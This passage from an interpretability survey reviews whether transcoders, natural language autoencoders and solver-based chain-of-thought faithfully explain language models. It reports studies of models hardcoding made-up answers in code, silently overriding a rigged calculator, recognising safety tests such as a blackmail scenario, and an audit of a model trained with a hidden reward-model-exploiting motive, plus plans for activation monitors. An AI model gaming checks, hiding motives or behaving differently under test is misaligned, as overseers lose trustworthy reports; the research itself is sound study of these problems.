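The steering results favour the per-layer explanation, because they come from changing the model's behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the model might still use a shallow lookup here, in which case the per-layer transcoder would be the one showing steps that the model doesn't take. Different teams trained the two Gemma transcoders, so some of the disagreement may also come from differences in training.

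When the researchers posted the work online, one reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The reader suggested testing the Boolean network on inputs other than +1 and −1. A simple lookup table would fail that test. For example, four features of the form

$$\text{ReLU}(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3)$$

add up to the right answer on all 16 original inputs. But if $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network outputs 1 and the four features output 0.

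The researchers replied that correct predictions on every input wouldn't prove faithfulness. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. They are right, but the objection also has some merit, since an explanation that never led to a wrong prediction would do little harm. The two sides disagree less if "predictions" includes the effects of interventions. Changing an intermediate result would affect the two programs differently, and researchers often use circuits to decide which internal values to change.

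One proposed remedy is to penalize each layer's vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to two layers is 2 instead of 1.41. The researchers had not tried this, but another commenter, Hansen, had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models, and it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. If the early features are shortcuts, the lower penalty for writing to several layers may not be the only reason for them.

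### Which features match the original MLP?

An MLP's neurons are hard to interpret, but they do the computing, so a researcher can check whether a transcoder's features resemble them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this for 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match the input and output directions of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test. A neuron in these models can activate positively or negatively, in response to different inputs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two possible features.

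Neuron features were a minority of each transcoder's features but were active unusually often. About two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of one transcoder's features but 63.8% of its activations. These shares depend on the threshold and the model. Averaged over the later half of each model, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of active features with the stricter threshold.

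Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared Jacobians to test whether each transcoder responded to tiny changes in its input as the MLP did. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The similarity was the same using only the neuron features and about 0.05 using only the other features, so the other features contributed almost nothing to the match.

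Even a perfect transcoder of this kind would score below 1. Each active feature responds to changes in only one direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 directions, while this MLP's input has 2,560 dimensions. A fairer baseline is the MLP itself, pruned to the same number of active neurons. In late layers, the pruned MLP scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. The transcoders could therefore have matched the full MLP more closely without using more features.

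Results on addition show why it would be rash to dismiss every feature that doesn't resemble a neuron. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the part of the model's internal state used for addition. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 did not. Removing only the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, so they consider those features to be artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The 24 seem to matter when the 63 are gone, much as later layers can compensate for a missing part.

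### Features that change with the random seed

If a feature reflects something in the original model, we would hope to find it again after retraining the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. The table shows how many features in one transcoder had a close match in the other.

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Share of those that were neuron features |
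|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of stable features. In the largest transcoder, about 98% of the features had no close match in the other run, which was trained from a different random start. Many features that didn't match neurons had also stayed close to their random starting directions during training, which helps explain why the two runs produced different features. A graph built from such features may reflect one training run of the transcoder as much as the model itself.

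These transcoders used a rule called TopK to keep only the 64 features with the highest activations. Results differed for transcoders that use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own activation threshold. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,144 features had about 67,000 stable ones, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the other stable features. This is a serious exception to their summary claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, especially since most of the 13 published transcoders use JumpReLU.

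Stability by itself is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The feature that memorised $p$ in Olah's example would probably reappear with any seed, because the repeated input and the sparsity penalty would be the same.

### Better predictions, worse reconstruction

If neurons are what transcoders capture most reliably, perhaps researchers could use the neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this worked badly until they added a trained matrix to correct each layer's pruned output. With this correction, the pruned model's next-token predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a model with transcoders. But the transcoders reproduced each MLP's output much more accurately.

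Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce has little effect on the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the neurons. The correction was trained partly to match the original model's final predictions, whereas most transcoders are trained only to match each MLP's output. For Gemma 3 4B, the correction also has about 6.5 million parameters per layer, so the pruned model is also a trained substitute for the original.

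Bushnaq and colleagues avoided this kind of unfairness when they compared transcoders with their method for splitting up a model's weights. They trained additional transcoders to match the original model's final predictions, then tested them in three ways:

- Every MLP is replaced, but each transcoder receives the input that the original model would have given the MLP.
- Every MLP is replaced, and errors from earlier transcoders carry forward.
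- Only one MLP is replaced at a time.

If the transcoders exactly replicated the MLPs' computations, the results should be similar in all three tests. A large difference would be a warning sign, but similar results wouldn't prove that the steps match. The Boolean lookup table, for example, would pass because it makes no errors on its training inputs.

### Concepts that neurons miss

Neurons have their own disadvantages as units of explanation. Their highest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker activations often mix unrelated topics. They also represent some specific concepts poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they selected the feature or neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated it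 most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of phrases with the transcoder and for none with neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, it did for 21.7% with one transcoder, 2.6% with another, and 0.6% with neurons, so success depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained.

Transcoders can also combine ambiguous neurons into clearer features. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons activate in one layer. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to various colours, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted". One transcoder had features that responded most strongly to "red" alone, and their vectors were close to combinations of a few neurons' vectors.

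Such features are easier to understand, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these concepts as units. A feature that correctly detects "social security" may still play no part in the model's computation. Their tests of faithfulness cover only tiny changes to the input, not the larger interventions that researchers usually make. They also studied mostly English text and models with at most 27 billion parameters, and relied on automated ratings of interpretability.

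Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence on cross-layer transcoders comes from only two small models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. That interpretation fits the Boolean example, but a feature that correctly summarised the work of several layers might not resemble any single neuron either.

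### When the true units are known

Features that don't match neurons are hard to judge because nobody knows what the right units are. To avoid this problem, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model with five MLP layers. In each layer, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons contribute to the output for any token. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier limit connections instead. Descriptions of individual neurons, written by a language model, predicted when those neurons would be active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Each MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors, so the right units are known.

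Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer. Each had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, the same as the MLP, so the transcoder could have copied the MLP perfectly. For each neuron, they found the most similar learned vector, and they averaged the cosine similarities.

| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the MLP's output, as a share of its variation | 0.01 | 0.038 |
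| Similarity to true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Similarity to true input vectors | 0.564 | not applicable |

The transcoder's error was only about 1%, but its output vectors were on average about 45 degrees from the true ones, a cosine similarity of about 0.7. This is much better than chance, since the best match among 8,192 random directions in this model would have a similarity of about 0.24, but it is far from an exact match. The input vectors, which determine when each feature becomes active, matched less well. These averages may also combine neurons that the transcoder recovered almost exactly with others that it missed.

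Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the transcoder outperformed the sparse autoencoder across several sparsity settings and training runs. They argue that a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour and so cannot use convenient but unfaithful features. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that transcoders use them less. The model was also tiny and trained only on simple children's stories. Still, the conditions were close to ideal for the transcoder, so a low error is even less reassuring for an MLP whose true units are unknown.

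Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found that an MLP can reproduce most of another's output while closely matching almost none of its neurons. They trained ordinary MLPs to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. An imitation with the same number of neurons closely matched 72.6% of those in the original and reproduced all but 2.3% of the variation in the original's output. One with an eighth as many neurons closely matched 0.9%, but still reproduced all but 15.2% of the variation.

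### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is to make the transcoder match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. In the example with $p$, the Jacobians for the first three numbers are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs are identical at $p$, but the extra ones in the second matrix show that each of the transcoder's outputs depends on all three inputs. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for such differences to the training loss:

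$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which is 6 here. Calculating full Jacobians for a large model would take a great deal of computation, so Olah instead nudges the input in a random direction $v$ and compares the two responses, $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ and $J_{\text{transcoder}}v$. Averaged over many random directions, the squared difference is proportional to the full penalty.

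In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, though some of the other features were still slightly wrong. Comparing slopes should also expose the Boolean shortcut, because when both XORs are true, a small increase in $e$ raises the original's second-layer output by the same amount but has no effect on the transcoder's.

A transcoder can satisfy the new penalty without using the right steps. For example, a feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x = 1$, so a sparsity term based on activation size adds little penalty, but its slope is 100. Training can add features like this to adjust the transcoder's slopes while hardly changing its outputs. Olah used a sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features regardless of size, which penalises these features more heavily. He also suggests penalising each feature's contribution to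 the Jacobian.

A perfect match may not even be desirable. Suppose a feature uses ten neurons that also serve other features. When the feature is active, the MLP responds strongly to changes in it, but also weakly to changes in about nine other directions, because the neurons are shared. Olah regards these weak responses as side effects. A transcoder that copied them would match the MLP better but would be harder to read.

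It is hard to decide which responses are side effects. A weak response might matter on some inputs but not others, and if a researcher intervenes on the original model, the model's side effects are part of the result. Olah expects better Jacobian matching to help but doesn't say how close the match should be.

Another approach changes the form of the stand-in. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, argue that transcoders break computations into too many tiny pieces. For addition, Anthropic's transcoders learned features for single pairs of final digits, like the earlier one for 6 and 9. Other research, however, suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replace each MLP with small matrices, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder feature always writes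 in one direction, but a matrix can treat different parts of its input differently, so a few active matrices can respond to changes in many directions.

On the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, this method's Jacobians were substantially closer to the MLP's than those of transcoders with the same number of active parts. The transcoders' match appeared to worsen with size, while the new method's was more stable. Larger transcoders also did slightly worse in the earlier intervention tests. However, the matrices are harder to interpret than features. Researchers can often recognise what activates a matrix, such as text in Spanish, without understanding what it does to the information passing through it.

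## If a text is enough to rebuild a model's internal state, is the text true?

Researchers who use transcoders have to work out what each feature means, whereas a natural language autoencoder writes a description for them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a vector from inside another model, and a second to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Even if the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description may still be wrong.

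The description is a bottleneck in the autoencoder, but not in the original model, which never reads it.

### How the two models train together

The first model, the verbaliser, receives a vector $h$ from the original model's residual stream in place of a word and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads $z$ and outputs a vector $R(z)$. Both start as copies of the original model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ comes from. Training minimises the average of

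$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to better reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained, calculated in the same way as a surrogate's fidelity. Always outputting the average vector scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

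This objective does not require readable text. Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received such a vector as input. The researchers therefore begin by asking Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Claude is given only the snippets, not the vectors. Training the verbaliser and reconstructor on these guesses gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A KL-divergence penalty also helps to keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without the initial training, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores rose.

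### What a good reconstruction proves

The reconstructor never sees $h$, so whatever it gets right about a particular vector must have come through the description. In the notation used earlier for leakage in concept models,

$$I(h; z) \ge I(h; R(z))$$

which means that the description contains at least as much information about the vector as the reconstruction does. A description unrelated to the vector could not score above 0. The verbaliser can't simply copy out its input either, since the training passages are longer than its descriptions. And because the reconstructor starts as a model that already understands English, the easiest way to tell it about rabbits is presumably to write "rabbit".

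There is some evidence that training works like this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they could predict what a vector should contain, such as a user's occupation when the context makes it clear. For three Claude models, the descriptions did better on these tests as the reconstruction score rose. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification test.

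But the inequality says nothing about what the words mean to a human reader. Suppose the verbaliser writes "this is about dogs" for every passage about baking, and "this is about baking" for every passage about dogs. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to read the two phrases the wrong way round, and the vectors would come out just as well. In general, if $V$ is the verbaliser and $\pi$ is any rule that swaps texts for one another, then

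$$V'(h) = \pi(V(h)), \qquad R'(z) = R(\pi^{-1}(z))$$

gives $R'(V'(h)) = R(V(h))$. The new pair has exactly the same reconstruction error as the old one, and all its descriptions could be false. Only the starting point and the penalty favour the honest version.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. It doesn't rule out a code in which "dogs" means baking, which would survive translation because the reconstructor would read "chiens" as baking too.

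The description and the vector can also differ in two more ordinary ways. First, the reconstructor can add content. Given a description of a nursery rhyme with a carrot thief, it may add "rabbit" to the vector although the description never mentions one. Second, the verbaliser can add claims that the reconstructor doesn't use, and these barely lower the score.

False claims are common. When the Opus 4.6 verbaliser was tested on ordinary text, a Claude model judged that the text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those naming particular people or things, and 24% of those about details. Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For a passage on Korean history, for example, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one,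 but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

### Starting from false descriptions

Later in 2026, independent researchers tested how much the result depends on Claude's initial guesses. They used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders for the model Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the guesses.

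Two of the changes were harmless. In one, the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every guess. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. In the other, Claude wove a love of Carthage into its guesses, which made it harder to cut out. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that more useful words could fill.

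The researchers then asked Claude to make its guesses false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training both verbalisers, the researchers ran them on 1,000 new snippets. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored them against the snippet, with partial credit. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, whereas earlier "plausibility" meant how convincing an explanation seems.

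| Initial guesses | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after | Variance explained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

After training, over 99% of the claims from the autoencoder that started from false guesses were still implausible, yet its reconstruction score was almost the same as the ordinary autoencoder's. Training also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate. A reader could not tell from the two scores alone which verbaliser to trust.

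This is close to the swapped code, but it may have a more ordinary explanation. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when told to make everything else up. The last part of a description usually concerns that word, and earlier work had found that removing this part ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two parts barely affected it. Training on only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses gave a score of 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the score. The researchers also suggest that the false claims follow the topic of the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn to decode. Either way, the score gives little support to the claims a reader would find most interesting.

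A quick follow-up trained the verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. It quoted poorly, and its first round-trip score was 0.19. Reinforcement learning also raised this score to 0.67. The resulting texts were loose imitations of the passage, often with the right last word but the wrong details.

The experiments covered one small, fairly old model, and the researchers trained on 20,000 documents where Anthropic had used 100,000. Their ordinary autoencoder also made true claims much less often than Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic's had a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. The fall from 21% to 7.6% may not occur in larger models, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such decline. A claim that is false of the text might also be true of the model's internal state if the model had misunderstood the text, but that can't plausibly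 explain 99% of the claims. One example is still enough to establish the main result, that a high reconstruction score does not guarantee a true description.

### Could the prompt alone have supplied the description?

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model's internals. If a model reads a passage about dogs and the verbaliser writes "dogs", a researcher could have learned that from the passage.

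In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. They examined two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts a vector into a language model's computation and prompts the model about it, which takes no extra training when the vector comes from that same model. LIT trains a model to answer questions about vectors. Researchers had tested both methods on simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. Li and colleagues added an obvious comparison by giving the same language model the question and the original text, without any vectors.

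| Method | Receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | vectors for the whole text | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | one vector | 38% | 27% |
| Plain prompting | the text | 64% | 68% |

They also trained a separate model to recover the text from the vectors. An ordinary Llama model that saw only this recovered text also averaged 64%. LIT could therefore have succeeded by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

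To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught a target model made-up facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports. Neither method recovered any of these facts from the target's vectors. A simple probe did poorly on a related version of the task, so the vectors may not have held much of this knowledge in an accessible form. The reverse test is more worrying. When only the describing model had learned the facts, it answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each question had few possible answers, but they must all have come from the describing model, since the target had never learned the facts.

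Li and colleagues used models of only eight billion parameters and did not test natural language autoencoders, but their worry still applies to them in a slightly different form. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the original model and has roughly the same knowledge, so a correct claim could come from the vector or from the verbaliser's own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer things that the vector does not encode. They also expect that a language model given the full text would do well on all five of their tests, so the tests are useful for tracking training but not for detecting privileged information.

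Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a better test in its work on evaluation awareness. Models sometimes recognise that they are in a safety test, and may behave differently as a result. The paper reports that descriptions showed signs of this awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned it, and in under 1% of real conversations. This difference could still come from the prompts, since a test is often recognisable from its prompt. So the researchers also kept the prompts the same and added a vector associated with being tested to the model's internal state. On all six evaluations they tried, descriptions then mentioned testing more often, and subtracting the vector had the opposite effect.

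The prompts can't explain that change, although the altered model may also have written different responses. The change shows that the verbaliser can detect something in the internal state, but an artificial push may be easier to detect than a suspicion the model forms by itself. The researchers point out that the percentages are not probabilities that the model believed it was being tested. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested less often than Claude's written reasoning did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it either.

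### Findings confirmed by other means

The best evidence for natural language autoencoders comes from cases where a description led researchers to a discovery they could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

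In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this explanation, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Attribution graphs are also incomplete, as earlier sections explained, but they don't depend on a verbaliser, so the two methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

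Editing a description tests whether the reconstructor interprets words as people do. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the descriptions suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's internal state. About half the time, the rhyme changed as intended, to "mouse" or "house". The edit might only have promoted the word "mouse", but a second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common.

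If the autoencoder had swapped the meanings of the two words, the edit should have pushed the model the other way. So the experiment is evidence against such a swap, at least for this pair of words. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The largest practical test was an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit the known flaws of reward models, which score answers during training. An AI auditor had to discover this hidden motive behind odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

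This verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had the hidden knowledge in its own weights. An auditor who only wants to find the motive may not care whether it came from the vector or the verbaliser, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular word. There is weak evidence that the vectors contributed. Text from autoencoders for a later layer mentioned some of the odd habits but not reward models, which fits earlier research that found a feature for the motive near the middle of the model but not in later layers.

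Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming findings by other methods. This is sensible for an investigation, where a false lead wastes some time. It helps less with monitoring, because if a description leaves out a dangerous plan, nobody has a reason to look further. Monitoring would also take a lot of compute, since the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every token it describes.

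Anthropic nevertheless wants to monitor its models' internal activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding neural networks to research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

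## If a solver runs the program a model wrote, does the program explain the answer?

The original model never reads the descriptions that a natural language autoencoder writes. In other systems, a language model writes a program and a separate solver runs it to get the answer, so the answer depends on what the model wrote. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a system and called it "faithful-by-construction".

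In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the answer may not follow from the reasoning. "Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (Lyu et al., 2023) proposes a method to fix this. In one of the paper's examples, John sells some of his 13 Lego sets for $15 each, buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left, and the model has to work out how many sets he still has. Its reasoning ended with John having had $200, and it then answered that he had 0 sets left. Nothing in the reasoning led to 0, and the correct answer is 2.

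### One problem, two stages

Another problem asks how many dozen eggs Claire eats in four weeks if she has a three-egg omelette every morning.

1. **Translation.** The language model turns the question into a program, with comments in English. A shortened version is:

```
eggs_per_day = 3
days = 4 * 7
eggs = eggs_per_day * days
answer = eggs / 12
```

2. **Problem solving.** A deterministic solver, here the Python interpreter, runs the program. It computes 28 days, then 84 eggs, then 7 dozen.

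Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting also got to 84 eggs, but gave 84 as the answer.

Other tasks need other solvers. When a user asks a robot to throw away a spilled coke and bring something to clean with, the model writes only the goal, which is to have the coke in the trash and a sponge with the user. A planning program then finds the eight actions that achieve it.

An early version of the paper reported results on ten datasets with Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model for writing code. The method beat chain-of-thought prompting on nine of them. The average gain was 4.4 percentage points on maths problems, 1.9 on planning, 4.0 on questions that need several facts, and 18.1 on working out family relationships from a story.

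### What the solver guarantees

If $m$ is the language model, $Q$ the question, $P$ the program and $E$ the solver, then

$$P = m(Q), \qquad A = E(P)$$

The guarantee covers only the second equation. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same answer, or change the 3 to a 2 and see how that affects the answer. But the program doesn't show why the model wrote it. Select-then-predict models have the same gap, since an unexplained selector reads the whole text.

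The guarantee doesn't cover the comments either, because the solver skips them. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments to match the code, so a comment could describe a step that the code never performs.

*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a system that sends logic problems to a solver in a similar way, and claims faithful reasoning only if the model translates the problem correctly. A correct translation is needed for a correct answer, but not for a faithful account of how the system computed it. If the model had written `days = 5 * 7`, the program would still show where the wrong answer came from.

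The solver also accepts whatever facts the model supplies. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, one program gives the density of a pear as 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and that of water as 1, and the solver compares them. The densities, which determine the answer, came from the model's memory.

### Programs that already contain the answer

Suppose that the model remembers Claire's problem from its training data and writes:

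```
answer = 7
```

The solver runs this program faithfully, and the answer follows from it. But the program explains nothing about how anyone found the 7.

Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, found many programs like this. They gave three cheaper models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 992 problems from Project Euler, a collection of maths problems with numerical answers. The models had to write code for each problem without testing it, and were told not to put in known answers. Of 7,593 pieces of code, 38.4% contained no attempt to compute an answer. Another 246 contained real computation but returned a fixed number instead of its result. Most of the fixed numbers were made up, since only 92 of the 1,843 that the researchers could check matched the published answer.

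For 792 problems, one model computed its answers with a function that multiplied the problem's number by 97, added 13 and scrambled the result. None of the answers were right. Anyone who reads this code will see that the answers are arbitrary, so in a sense the code explains them perfectly. But the guarantee that the program produced the answer is of little use to someone who knows only that a program ran.

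In formal logic, the equivalent trick is to state the conclusion as an assumption. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists this error and notes that a valid proof can rest on an unfaithful translation. Separating translation from proof did not solve the problem. GPT-5 invented assumptions during the proof stage, which comparing the two stages can reveal. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premises in the first stage, and a language model judge could not detect this.

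Some additions are less blatant. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that a model translating a legal premise into logic added permissions and obligations that the premise did not contain. The solver was strict and often did not derive conclusions that language models accepted. But even a strict solver cannot distinguish assumptions that came from the legal text from those the model added.

### Had the model already solved the problem?

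Current reasoning models write a long reasoning text before the program, and they often solve the problem there. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 outputs from three such models on scheduling, logic puzzles and planning. Although the models were prompted to leave the solving to the program, they tried out or ruled out possible solutions in 85% of the reasoning texts and reached a complete answer in 77%.

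Most programs then recomputed the answer from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran took some or all of the answer from the reasoning text. The table shows what happened when the answer in the text was wrong.

| How the program used the earlier answer | Programs that ran | Correct despite a wrong earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Printed it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Fixed part of it in the code | 88 | 1 of 13 |
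| Searched, but in an order chosen to find it | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Computed independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

Checking outputs can't separate these groups when the earlier answer is right. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer passed. The count of 47 is also weak evidence about models in general, because 40 of those programs came from one model on one scheduling task.

Independent programs weren't always a fresh check either. In 37 of the 84 cases where the earlier answer was wrong, the independent program printed the same wrong answer. The model may have misread the question once and carried the mistake into both. The language model that labelled the programs may also have missed some subtle borrowing, though it agreed with reference labels in 57 of 60 cases.

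A model might even have settled on an answer before writing anything. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 that predicted its final answers to multiple-choice questions better than chance before it began reasoning. On harder science questions, the answer became predictable much more gradually. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe may only be detecting a word the model is about to write. In its experiments, a probe for the final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. That warning applies less when the answer is predictable before a long stretch of reasoning, but even then the model hasn't necessarily decided on it. None of these experiments involved programs.

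### Asking a model to follow its own structure

Many systems have no solver. Instead, the model is instructed to fill in a checklist or write out intermediate steps, and then to base its answer on them. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested whether the answer depends on this intermediate structure. It used tasks where a fixed rule $C$ turns the structure into an answer, so that each edit to the structure leads to one correct answer.

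For example, a function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as $y$ and returns $2y$. For an input of 3, the model writes $y = 4$ and answers 8. The researchers change the 4 to a 7, leave the question unchanged and ask the model to continue from the edited steps. A model that uses the edited steps should answer 14.

If $m_i$ is the model's own structure for problem $i$ and $y_i$ its answer, and $m_i^*$ and $y_i^*$ are the edited structure and the new answer, the strict score is

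$$F_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(m_i^*) = y_i^*\big]$$

The table compares the share of problems where the answer follows the model's own structure before any edit with the share where the answer follows the structure both before and after the edit. The averages cover 12 models, the largest of which was Qwen3 235B.

| Task and structure | Before edit, average | Before and after, average | Before edit, largest model | Before and after, largest model |
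|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers with a checklist | 63% | 46% | 83% | 70% |
| Checking claims with yes-or-no questions | 70% | 46% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking statements with a table query | 29% | 22% | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output from its steps | 46% | 23% | 74% | 16% |

A lack of arithmetic skill can't explain the large drop in the last row, because doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4. The largest model probably worked out the answer from the function itself, which was still in the prompt. The answer 8 is correct for the original question and would be sensible from an assistant that had noticed a mistake, but it shows that the written steps did not determine the result.

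The models generally followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that repaired one. This matters most to people who hope to correct a model by editing its work. For example, a doctor who fixes a wrong item on a model's diagnostic checklist can't assume that the diagnosis will change.

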